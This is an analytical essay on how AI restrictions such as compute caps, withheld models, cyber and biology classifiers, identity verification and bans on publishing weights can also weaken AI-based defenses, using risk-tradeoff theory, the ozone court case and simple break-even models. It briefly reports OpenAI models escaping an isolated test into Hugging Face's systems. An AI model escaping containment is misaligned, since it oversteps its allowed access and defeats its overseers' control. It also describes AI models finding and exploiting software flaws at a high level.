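# Risk-Risk Tradeoffs in AI Regulation: When Limits on AI Also Limit AI-Based Defenses

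## Kinds of AI restriction and the defenses they can reach

Governments and AI companies restrict artificial intelligence by limiting the computing power that goes into a model, withholding finished models from the public, blocking certain requests and checking who is asking. These measures are usually meant to reduce a particular danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, which analysts call the target risk. But some of the people who lose access, such as a hospital's security team or a laboratory developing a vaccine, would have used the model to prevent harm. If the restriction hinders their work, it creates a new danger, called a countervailing risk. Analysts who study risk-risk tradeoffs ask whether the danger a measure removes outweighs the danger it adds.

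The difficulty comes from dual-use capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that are useful for both attack and defense. For example, in early 2026 researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on widely used programs. They placed a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code, run the program and check its guesses. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. OpenBSD's maintainers needed that finding to write a fix, which they did, but an attacker could have used it to bring down a company's network.

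Anthropic did not set out to train Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes them to general progress in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and observes that the same progress made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. A developer cannot easily keep the ability to repair flaws while removing the ability to exploit them.

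This conflict is sharp in three protective uses of AI. The first is cyber defense, which includes repairing flaws, spotting intruders and cleaning up after them. The second is biosurveillance, which means watching for disease outbreaks, together with the medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests) needed once an outbreak begins. The third is the oversight of AI systems themselves. Developers and outside researchers use software, much of it AI, to test models, monitor them and stop dangerous output. The need for such tools is practical. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* how OpenAI's models got out of a supposedly isolated test in July 2026 and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

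### What a restriction acts on

Some restrictions act on training, the process that turns data and computing power into a model. A government can cap computing power or order a pause in the training of stronger models. The United States came close to such a cap in January 2025 with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule to limit how much computing power most countries could import. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

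Limits on training have the widest reach, because no vetting scheme can give a defender an ability that no model has. If skill at repairing software grows out of general progress, a cap or pause that slows general progress also slows software repair, drug design and the monitoring of AI. The net effect on oversight could go either way, since a pause also holds back the models that need monitoring. Import caps also affect defenders abroad who want hardware only to run a model in their own country, not to train one.

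A developer can instead remove dangerous material, such as data on pathogens, from the training data, which is a much narrower restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites evidence that such filtering resists later tampering ten times better than safeguards added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A bank's security team would probably never notice the loss, but a team using the same model to identify an unfamiliar virus might.

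Other restrictions limit a model's release without changing the model itself. Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on April 7, it gave the model to eleven partner organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Organizations lobbied for access over the next two months, and by early June the company had widened access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

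Withholding a model in this way affects every defender who is not on the list, but unequally. When a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, everyone who runs Linux and installs the update is safer, including a school district that is not on the list. But the repair does not protect the district's own old and unusual software. Staged releases tend to reach "trailing-edge" organizations last. Woodward and Rogoyski point to research on these organizations, which have little money and aging systems, face stronger attackers, and cannot absorb AI defenses.

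Restrictions on use apply to each request. A model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, may step in and block the exchange. For Claude Fable 5, a model it offered to the general public in 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
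| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until better controls on access exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, reading logs, responding to incidents | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

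The blocks in the lower rows come from what the company calls a safety margin, which means setting the classifier to stop requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. This catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, or blocked requests that were harmless or protective. Penetration testers are affected most, because their job is to do what attackers do. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use even some techniques in the prohibited class, such as evading security software.

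Biologists face the same kind of restriction. Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 sent a large share of dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model, and Anthropic did not recommend either for professional biology research or drug development. An updated classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests than the one used at launch, but Anthropic still has it block dual-use questions and some that are very likely benign. A restriction aimed at makers of biological weapons therefore also limits the people who would design countermeasures.

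A company or government can also restrict users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security professionals who verify their identity face fewer blocks. Since October 6, 2026, the program has had three tiers. Individuals can enter only the lowest, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Penetration testing and exploit development are open only to organizations, and the highest tier, for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, involves a review with the US government. Everyday code review and patching need no verification. These rules therefore restrict skilled defenders with few formal credentials, such as an independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, or a new testing firm with no accreditation and less than a year on the business register.

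Rules based on nationality sort users more crudely, and they can affect people they exempt. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licenses before foreigners could use two Anthropic models. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The remaining kind of restriction concerns the publication of weights, the numerical parameters a model uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. The developer cannot take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. A law that forbade or delayed publication would affect defenders who cannot afford a closed model, hospitals that are not allowed to send patient data to an outside company, and governments that worry the United States could cut off their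 access. It would also affect researchers who study the inside of models to learn how to oversee them.

Published weights also weaken restrictions on use and on users, because an attacker can run an open-weight model offline, where no classifier screens requests and no one checks the user's identity. Bengio and colleagues count this among the main limits of current safeguards against AI-assisted hacking. It is also a large part of the argument that restrictions deprive defenders of AI tools, since defenders mostly obey the terms of service.

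### Offense-defense balance

How much a lost tool matters depends partly on the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. The concept comes from the study of war, where scholars used it to judge how likely states were to fight. In computer security, the scholar Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance depends on the cost of building and running a capable organization, which differs greatly from one attacker or defender to the next. Woodward and Rogoyski agree with her that it is too simple to assume, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders must guard them all.

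Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. An attacker with the same model would have paid the same amount. After the search, the attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to write repairs, test them and get users to install them. The repairs can also help the attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, already public but not yet delivered to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

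Carlini and colleagues nonetheless expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software and watch for crashes. People feared at first that attackers would use fuzzers to find flaws faster, and attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for securing open-source software. The analogy is reasonable, but it is a single case and comes from employees of the company that built the model. They also allow that attackers may benefit first if developers are careless about release.

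Evidence from software doesn't establish whether AI favors attack or defense in general. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the same system can favor attack in one field and defense in another, and that the outcome depends heavily on who has access and how the developer releases the model. Defense may be harder in biology than in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

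The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a dilemma about resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. AI can strengthen resilience by finding flaws before criminals do or by speeding up work on vaccines. Yet defensive research may help attackers, who can use the same tools to find flaws. Bengio and colleagues also warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology and weaken national security. They make no recommendation and find little evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI-related harms. Their review appeared in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its account of what AI can do in cyber conflict is already dated, and the dilemma has become more pressing.

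### Three questions about a defense

Claims that a restriction disarms defenders often run together three things that need separate answers.

Many defenses do not use AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that most successful break-ins still result from basic failings such as outdated software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A second login step or an offline backup helps against these without any AI. Quarantine, contact tracing and antibiotic stockpiles don't depend on AI either. A limit on AI models does not take away any of these defenses, although faster attackers may put them under more strain.

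Some defenses use AI but don't need the capability that a restriction removes, including many outbreak-detection systems. A program that scans clinic reports for an unusual cluster of fevers relies on pattern recognition. It doesn't use a model that can troubleshoot virology experiments, so it would work just as well after a developer deleted pathogen data from such a model. A tool meant to recognize an engineered virus from its genetic sequence is a less clear case, because knowledge of what makes a sequence dangerous is close to the knowledge that the restriction targets.

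In software, the answer is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the generation before Mythos Preview, was poor at writing exploits, yet Anthropic's researchers used it to report 112 Firefox bugs, all of them real. Much repair work could evidently continue without the stronger model. But human reviewers had missed the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years.

The harm from a staged release or a verification queue depends partly on how soon the defense needs the capability. Both delay a defender's access, and the likely length of the wait depends on how soon something similar becomes available elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. It puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A half-year delay is a modest loss for a defender if attackers are waiting too, but a serious one if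 a hostile intelligence service already has a comparable model or an epidemic has begun. Project Glasswing uses the same interval to give chosen defenders a head start before such abilities spread. A ban on publishing weights would remove the substitute that defenders were waiting for.

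## Target risks and countervailing risks

The terms target risk and countervailing risk come from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. A countervailing risk can be small, as when a drug that eases a headache upsets the stomach, or more serious, as when airbags that save adults kill some children.

Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), develops the idea by comparing regulation with medicine. Iatrogenic injuries are those that medical care causes, such as a reaction to a drug. A Harvard study of more than 30,000 patient records from New York State found such injuries in 3.7% of hospital stays, and 14% of the injuries were fatal. Applied to the whole country, those rates imply more than 150,000 deaths a year, more than car and workplace accidents combined. Many of the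 victims were already very ill, so the years of life lost are probably less striking.

Hospitals are worth keeping open despite these injuries, and Wiener likewise thinks that thirty years of health and safety regulation almost certainly did more good than harm. But he thinks regulators would do better still if they looked for side effects as systematically as a good hospital does. Most of the injuries in the Harvard study did not result from a doctor's error. Wiener puts most of the blame on fragmentation, as when one specialist prescribes a drug without learning of an allergy that another has recorded. Government agencies have the same problem, because each works on its own danger and has little reason to track harm in another's field. AI developers may have it too, if the team that tightens a biology filter never hears from the vaccine laboratories that use the model.

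### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener classify tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is the same kind of harm as the target risk, and whether it affects the same people. The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), set out the resulting four types:

- **Risk offset** (same harm, same people). Surgery on the carotid artery prevents many strokes but causes some.
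- **Risk substitution** (different harm, same people). Chlorine in drinking water kills microbes but may give some of the people who drink it cancer.
- **Risk transfer** (same harm, different people). Recycling lead batteries keeps lead out of the environment in general but exposes people who live near the smelter.
- **Risk transformation** (different harm, different people). Fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but may put drivers in smaller cars that protect them less in a crash.

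AI restrictions can produce all four. Each of the illustrative cases below assumes that the defender has no equally good alternative.

| | Same kind of harm | Different kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Same people** | *Offset:* a safety classifier stops criminals from using a model against a bank, but also stops the bank's own penetration testers, who would have found the flaw that a criminal later uses | *Substitution:* a filter on drug-design questions makes a chemical or biological attack on the public less likely, but delays a medicine that the same public needs |
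| **Different people** | *Transfer:* a cap on chip exports protects one country from AI-assisted cyberattacks, but leaves organizations in an importing country without the hardware to run a defensive model | *Transformation:* a ban on publishing weights makes a biological attack less likely, but exposes patients to break-ins at hospitals that may not send their data to an outside company |

Rascoff and Revesz criticize Graham and Wiener in other respects, but they see two practical uses for this scheme. It helps explain why agencies overlook some harms, because different agencies usually handle different kinds of harm. It also identifies measures that make some people safer by putting others at greater risk, which may be unfair even if total risk falls.

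Oversight of AI systems fits the table badly. A law against publishing weights might prevent outside researchers from studying the inside of a strong model, which would remove a source of warnings about many different harms. A model that nobody has examined closely might break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, or help someone make a weapon. If the law was meant to prevent cyberattacks, a break-in that researchers could have foreseen is an offset or a transfer. If it was meant to prevent biological attacks, the same break-in is a substitution or a transformation. An analyst can still use the table by classifying each harm that oversight would have prevented separately, but that requires guessing what the researchers would have found.

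Rascoff and Revesz also sort tradeoffs by how directly the harm follows from the rule. In the most direct cases, the rule takes away a benefit that the restricted thing used to provide. Banning sodium nitrite in food, for example, would remove a carcinogen but also a protection against botulism. Defenders who lose access to an AI model similarly lose the protection it provided. Other harms depend on how people respond to the rule. After the United States banned cyclamate sweeteners as carcinogens, people turned to saccharin, which researchers also linked to cancer. Users blocked from an AI model can likewise turn to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards and no monitoring.

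Safety measures may also make people less careful. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that child-resistant caps led parents to store medicines less carefully, which he called a lulling effect. Similarly, a company that believes dangerous models are safely locked away might postpone its software updates. These indirect harms are possible but harder to demonstrate, because they depend on more steps, any of which may not happen.

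### Weighing one risk against another

In Wiener's view, no risk is acceptable or unacceptable by itself. A patient may accept very dangerous surgery for a brain tumor but refuse a headache cure that causes mild nausea. The comparison between risks depends on each harm's likelihood, severity and type, how many people it affects and who they are, when it occurs, and how certain the estimates are.

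A filter that blocks dual-use biology questions is meant to prevent a deliberate epidemic, which is unlikely in any one year but could kill a very large number of people. The harm the filter causes, such as delaying a laboratory's work by a week, is more likely but usually smaller. Both harms could in principle affect everyone, and both are hard to estimate. A developer can count the blocked questions but not the treatments that the answers would have led to, and estimates of the chance of an attack rest mostly on expert judgment.

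The remaining factors involve values as well as facts. Many people consider deliberate killing worse than illness, even when the number of deaths is the same. They may also object less to a danger that someone accepts for pay than to one that others impose. Harm can also fall more heavily on people who are already disadvantaged. In the Harvard study, injuries caused by medical care were more common among uninsured patients and in hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods. With AI, large companies can apply for special access that small clinics may not know exists. Timing matters too, because the filter starts to hinder researchers the day a developer switches it on, while the attack may come years later or never.

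An analyst must also choose the right baseline. Wiener points out that cleaning up toxic waste adds to workers' risk only to the extent that the job is more dangerous than the one they would otherwise have had. Likewise, when a filter sends a virologist's question to a weaker model, the virologist loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which is almost nothing if the weaker model answers correctly.

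Wiener objects to the common habit in risk assessment of making cautious assumptions about the target risk alone. If an agency deliberately overestimates the danger of a substance, it will regulate more strictly, and the stricter rule may do more harm than the substance would have done. Safety margins in AI classifiers raise the same problem. Blocking whatever resembles an attack is a precaution against attackers, but it is careless to do this without estimating what defenders lose.

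Regulators can compare these risks without a complete set of numbers. Analysis takes time, and the target risk continues in the meantime. Wiener therefore advises regulators to minimize the combined losses from deliberation and mistakes, which means less thorough analysis when a decision is urgent and more thorough analysis when the stakes are high. Decisions about a new AI model are often both urgent and important, so this advice gives regulators reasons both to limit their analysis and to extend it.

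### Risk-superior moves

Graham and Wiener borrow a diagram from economics to show when a tradeoff is unavoidable. One axis measures protection against the target risk, and the other protection against the countervailing risk. A curve, the risk protection frontier, joins the best combinations a society can achieve with its present resources and technology. A society on the curve can increase one protection only by reducing the other.

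Airbags illustrate this. By early 1997, passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Carmakers could move along the curve by making the bags inflate less forcefully, which would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag that saves more adults and kills fewer children would shift the curve outward. Wiener calls such a change risk-superior because it reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk.

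Making a safety classifier stricter blocks more attackers but also more defenders. A classifier that better distinguishes between them could block more attackers and fewer defenders. Anthropic's updated biology classifier, which blocks far fewer harmless requests than the one it replaced, achieves this only if it also catches more dangerous requests. If it catches fewer, Anthropic has reduced one risk by increasing the other. Special access for vetted defenders is another possible risk-superior move, meaning one that reduces both risks.

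The diagram does not show which point on the curve is best, and a real policy may well lie inside the curve. In that case, a better-designed rule could reduce both risks without any new technology. This is one reason to doubt a claim that safety requires a particular loss to defenders.

### Compliance costs and the argument that richer is safer

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the monetary value of a rule's benefits with the cost of complying. A thorough analysis would subtract countervailing risks from the benefits, but according to Wiener, agencies typically left them out. Countervailing risks are easy to confuse with compliance costs, but they can arise even when compliance is free. Insulating a house, for example, can pay for itself and still trap polluted air indoors. Similarly, a safety classifier may cost its developer very little to run and still keep a hospital's security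 team from testing the hospital's network.

Some scholars also argue that compliance costs themselves kill people. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in his 1980 essay *Richer Is Safer* that wealthier people and societies tend to be healthier. If a rule makes people poorer, they have less to spend on food, housing and medical care, and some will die earlier. Economists call the attempt to count these deaths health-health analysis. In 1999 Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi estimated one additional death for every $15 million of lost income.

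A made-up example shows how the health-health test differs from a cost-benefit test. Suppose a rule costs $150 million and prevents 12 deaths. If every $15 million in costs leads to one death, the rule causes 10 deaths, so it saves two lives on balance and passes the health-health test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a life at about $6 million in 1999 dollars, which makes the 12 lives worth $72 million. That is less than half of what the rule costs, so it fails the cost-benefit test.

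The method caused a political dispute in 1992. The White House budget office suspended its review of a proposal to limit more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that the expense could reduce workers' jobs and income and so harm their health. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". Congress's investigators concluded that the office had used the method incorrectly and as a way around a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis, and the office backed down. Researchers have also questioned the figures, because a temporary loss of income affects health differently from a permanent one, and comparisons between rich and poor countries don't show what effect a particular rule will have.

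Wiener compares health-health analysis to triage, in which a hospital that cannot treat all its patients at once decides whom to treat first. Countervailing risks are more like the side effects of a drug, which would occur even if the hospital had unlimited supplies. Rascoff and Revesz find this distinction too sharp and count both as risk tradeoffs. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because the two kinds of argument need different evidence. Someone who argues that AI regulation causes deaths by slowing economic growth needs an estimate for the whole economy, while someone who argues that a rule takes tools away from defenders needs to show which defenders lost which tools and what they could no longer do.

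In *Health-Health Tradeoffs* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the name more broadly, for any case in which reducing one health risk increases another, through lost income or otherwise. He proposed that Congress require agencies to ensure, as far as feasible, that their rules do not create risks greater than the ones they reduce. Under his proposal, courts would normally defer to an agency that had weighed both risks and closely scrutinize one that had not. Graham and Wiener would go further and let judges strike down a rule, only as a last resort, when they had strong reason to think it did more harm than good.

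In 2003, when Graham was in charge of its regulatory reviews, the budget office adopted part of this thinking in Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on how to analyze regulations. The circular defines a countervailing risk as a harmful economic, health, safety or environmental consequence of a rule that the rule's direct costs do not already include. Graham and Wiener use the term more narrowly, for risks to health, safety and the environment. The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. The circular is guidance for federal agencies, so it does not require an AI company to analyze countervailing risks before withholding a model.

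### The ozone that blocks sunlight

The closest legal precedent for restricting something that both harms and protects is probably the regulation of ground-level ozone. This ozone is a main ingredient of smog and damages the lungs, but it also absorbs some of the ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Reducing it might therefore slightly increase cases of both diseases.

In July 1997 EPA tightened the national limit on ground-level ozone to 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Trade associations, small businesses and several states challenged the agency's new air standards in court, arguing that EPA had ignored ozone's benefits. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to consider "all identifiable effects" of a pollutant on public health. EPA replied that this meant only the effects that make a substance a pollutant, which excluded any benefits.

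In *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reading and held that EPA "cannot ignore the possible health benefits of ozone." Judge Stephen Williams thought it "bizarre" that a health law would limit the agency to "only one half of a substance's health effects". The court ordered EPA to determine whether ground-level ozone has a protective effect and, if so, to assess the net effect on health. It also saw no reason for "imposing a higher information threshold for beneficent effects", a passage that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments Regarding the National Ambient Air Quality* quoted to the agency. Rascoff and Revesz point out that David Tatel, one of the three judges, dissented from another part of the decision but not from this one.

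When EPA appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, it did not contest the ruling on ultraviolet light. The justices decided the case in 2001 on other grounds. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in a separate opinion that a rule likely to harm health more than it helps cannot be "requisite to protect the public health", the Act's standard.

EPA then did the comparison and left the limit unchanged. Its final response, *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Ozone* (2003), describes strong evidence that ozone harms the lungs, some of it from experiments in which volunteers breathed the gas. The agency estimated that in nine urban areas, about 58,000 children who spend time outdoors would suffer a large drop in lung function at least once a year under the 0.08 limit, compared with 97,000 under a limit of 0.09.

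The evidence about ultraviolet light was much weaker. EPA would have had to predict how ozone levels would change from place to place as states complied, and then how much more ultraviolet light people would receive, which depends partly on whether they sunbathe or cover up. The agency found the effect too uncertain to justify a looser standard, and judged that it would probably be very small under plausible assumptions.

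Lutter, whose research the challengers had relied on, and Howard Gruenspecht objected that EPA had spent twenty months without updating its risk assessment or gathering new information. The criticism has some force, because an agency that does no new research can always find an effect uncertain. Still, it was reasonable for EPA to give more weight to measured effects on one side than to a long chain of assumptions on the other.

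The ruling depends on the wording of the Clean Air Act, so it doesn't oblige AI regulators to count lost defenses. Its reasoning is still useful because the court separated the duty to count a protective effect from any conclusion about the effect's size. But EPA's grounds for setting the effect aside may not apply to AI. The risk EPA was targeting was well documented, whereas the chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic may be as hard to estimate as the chance that blocking the model delays a vaccine. If so, uncertainty doesn't justify ignoring only one of these risks.

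Ozone is also a simpler case because it absorbs the same light whatever the government does, while attackers and defenders change their tools when the rules change. People worried about losing ozone's protection can also protect themselves from the sun, for example by wearing a hat.

### Benefits that nobody was aiming for

Rascoff and Revesz accept that rules can have harmful side effects, but they complain that analysts look for these and forget the helpful ones, which they call ancillary benefits. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to reduce air pollution, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. The medical analogy covers helpful side effects too. Aspirin began as a painkiller and turned out to prevent heart attacks. Even thalidomide, which doctors stopped prescribing in 1961 because it caused birth defects, later proved useful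 against a complication of leprosy.

An analysis that adds up only the bad side effects will make regulation look worse than it is. Rascoff and Revesz trace this bias to the history of the method, which gained influence in the 1980s and 1990s among people who wanted less regulation. Several bills in Congress would have required agencies to report the new risks their rules created, but not the additional risks they reduced. Court cases can have a similar effect, since companies that oppose a rule have a reason to sue over its side effects. (Revesz had represented environmental groups before the Supreme Court in the ozone case, although those briefs did not deal with risk tradeoffs.)

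Graham and Wiener had anticipated the objection and argued that ancillary benefits are rarer than countervailing risks. In their account, organized groups persuade officials to reduce a danger to themselves, and the resulting harm falls on people who have no voice in the decision. Officials face no similar pressure to produce accidental benefits. If they did notice one, they would seek political support from the people who gained, or narrow the rule to avoid giving the benefit away for free.

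Rascoff and Revesz answer that this could explain at most two of the four types, those in which risk moves from one group to another. Officials usually hear from several competing groups. They also often cannot reduce a rule's other benefits. For example, a strict limit on sulfur dioxide from power plants will also reduce greenhouse gases, even if no one intends it. Supporters of a rule also have an incentive to point out its other benefits, because doing so wins them allies.

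Rascoff and Revesz have the stronger logical argument, since there is no good reason to count harmful side effects and ignore beneficial ones. But they do not show that ancillary benefits are as large or as common as countervailing risks. Like Wiener, they give a list of examples, and Wiener at least warns that some of his are probably exaggerated. Wiener also disputes the suggestion that the method is a tool for opponents of regulation. Worse floods caused by dams and bystander deaths caused by police chases are countervailing risks too, and concerns about them come more often from the left.

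Official practice has since moved toward Rascoff and Revesz's position. Circular A-4, written under Graham a year after their article, calls for agencies to consider ancillary benefits and countervailing risks together. Agencies now sometimes rely heavily on ancillary benefits. When EPA limited mercury from power plants in 2011, nearly all of the benefits it valued in dollars came from an accompanying fall in fine particles, and critics accused the agency of using side benefits to justify an expensive rule. Analysis can evidently also be biased in favor of ancillary benefits, the opposite of the bias that Rascoff and Revesz described.

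Restrictions on AI could have several kinds of ancillary benefits. If a developer keeps a model's weights private to prevent biological misuse, a hostile government that wants the model for cyberattacks has to steal it instead of downloading it. Identity checks meant to stop hackers may also make it harder for a competitor to collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them. A delay for biological testing gives software companies more time to fix flaws before attackers get the same model. If a developer may release a model only once its safeguards work, the developer has a financial reason to improve them, including by reducing false positives that keep customers away.

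These benefits are plausible, but each needs its own evidence. Extra time helps only if people use it to make repairs. An analyst must also avoid counting the same benefit twice. Project Glasswing, for example, delays public access mainly to let defenders repair software first, so the analyst should not count those repairs again as a side benefit.

The companies that develop AI have a commercial interest in this debate. A rule that keeps a model from defenders also keeps it from paying customers, so a developer that opposes the rule has good reason to emphasize defenders such as hospitals and security teams. A developer that already vets its users may prefer a rule that forces its rivals to do the same, which gives it a reason to emphasize attackers. These motives don't make either argument wrong. The businesses that raised the skin cancer argument in the ozone case wanted a looser smog limit,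 and the court still held that EPA had to address it.

Graham and Wiener's concern about people without a voice applies here too. A school district with one technician is unlikely to comment on a proposed AI rule, and so are the people a future attack would harm. Regulators can partly make up for this by asking both sides for the same quality of evidence. They can ask a company that complains of lost defenses how many verified defenders its filters blocked and what those defenders did instead. A regulator that defends a delay because it gives owners time to repair their systems should be able to report how many systems were repaired.

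## When a restriction raises total risk

The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate when lost defenses outweigh prevented attacks, and is not an estimate for any real policy. Let A be the harm that attacks would do without any defenses, and D the share of that harm that defenses stop. The expected loss is then A(1 − D).

A restriction cuts attacks by a fraction a, which reduces the target risk. It also lowers the share that defenses stop by an amount x, which creates a countervailing risk. The loss becomes A(1 − a)(1 − D + x). Setting the two losses equal and solving for x gives the break-even point. Total risk rises when

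x > (1 − D) × a / (1 − a)

Suppose there are 100 attacks (A = 100) and defenders stop 90% of them (D = 0.9), so the loss is 10. A restriction cuts attacks by 20%, but it also takes away some of the defenders' tools, and D falls to 0.87. The loss rises to 80 × 0.13 = 10.4. D could have fallen by up to 2.5 percentage points without increasing the loss, but it fell by 3. If D had started at 0.5, it could have fallen by up to 12.5 points.

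The table shows how many points of defense a restriction can cost before total risk rises.

| Share of harm that defenses stop | Attacks cut by 10% | Attacks cut by 20% | Attacks cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |

A restriction is easier to get wrong when defenses are strong, because few attacks succeed to begin with and a small loss of protection raises that number by a large proportion. A 3-point drop in the share of attacks blocked increases successful attacks by 30% if 10% succeeded before, but by only 6% if half did. The margin is also hard to measure. A company that tested its defenses against 100 sample attacks would have a standard error of about 3 points, more than the whole margin in the example.

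Whether a restriction raises total risk depends largely on whether other defenses would catch the attacks the lost tool used to stop. Suppose a company's defenses work as independent layers, and a restriction removes one that stops a share s of the attacks reaching it. Total risk then rises if s is greater than a, the share by which the restriction reduces attacks, however strong the other layers are. For example, if the lost layer stopped 10% of the attacks reaching it and the restriction reduces attacks by 20%, total risk falls. Even strong defenses are fragile when nothing else catches what the lost tool used to stop, because all of those attacks now succeed.

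Defenses can also be fragile because they depend on speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defenses without being detected. In that model, slowing defenders slightly relative to attackers raises the chance of a breach as much as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can recover some of the lost time without AI, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

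### When both sides lose the same tool

In the model, a and x are separate numbers, but a limit on a dual-use capability usually affects both. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies the reverse case, in which attackers and defenders both invest more. One of its models concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found but the defender has not.

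Suppose an attacker and a defender each search at random for the ten flaws in a program. If each finds two, the attacker can expect 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 zero-days, because the defender has missed eight of the ten flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed, and later helps the defender, because few flaws are left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

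The same restriction can therefore help or hurt, depending on where the two sides start. If it cuts the number of flaws each side finds from five to two, zero-days fall from 2.5 to 1.6, but if it cuts that number from eight to five, zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.5. The break-even formula gives the same answers. In the second case, attackers find 37.5% fewer flaws, which would offset a drop of up to 12 points in the defender's share, but that share drops by 30 points.

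This result depends on the defender being able to find every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest and that a flaw becomes harmless once the defender finds it. They also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts.

Some contests never reach the stage that favors defense. In a simple model of missile defense, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number that hit, so halving both would halve the damage. Parts of biology may be similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even with a very capable protein model, defenders may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Where that is true, defenders gain little from the model, x is small, and the case for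 restriction is stronger.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that the theory assumes defenders invest in security. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. For a business without such a policy, better tools for finding flaws won't be enough for defense to win. Restricting attackers may be the only part of an AI policy that protects that business directly, although it still benefits when its suppliers fix their products.

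### Attackers who find a substitute

The fraction a should count only the harm that a restriction prevents. Suppose a rule shuts out attackers who cause 20% of the harm, but the attackers behind half of that harm switch to an open-weight model and do as much damage as before. Then a is 10%, and with D at 0.9 the break-even loss of defense drops from 2.5 percentage points to 1.1. If all the attackers who were shut out switch, any loss of defense increases total risk.

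Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem formally. When a developer withholds a model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute, which they might build, steal, buy through an intermediary or download from a foreign developer. In the model, each group finds one at a random time. If attackers tend to find theirs sooner, withholding gives them an advantage in access. Commey's baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, but these values were not measured.

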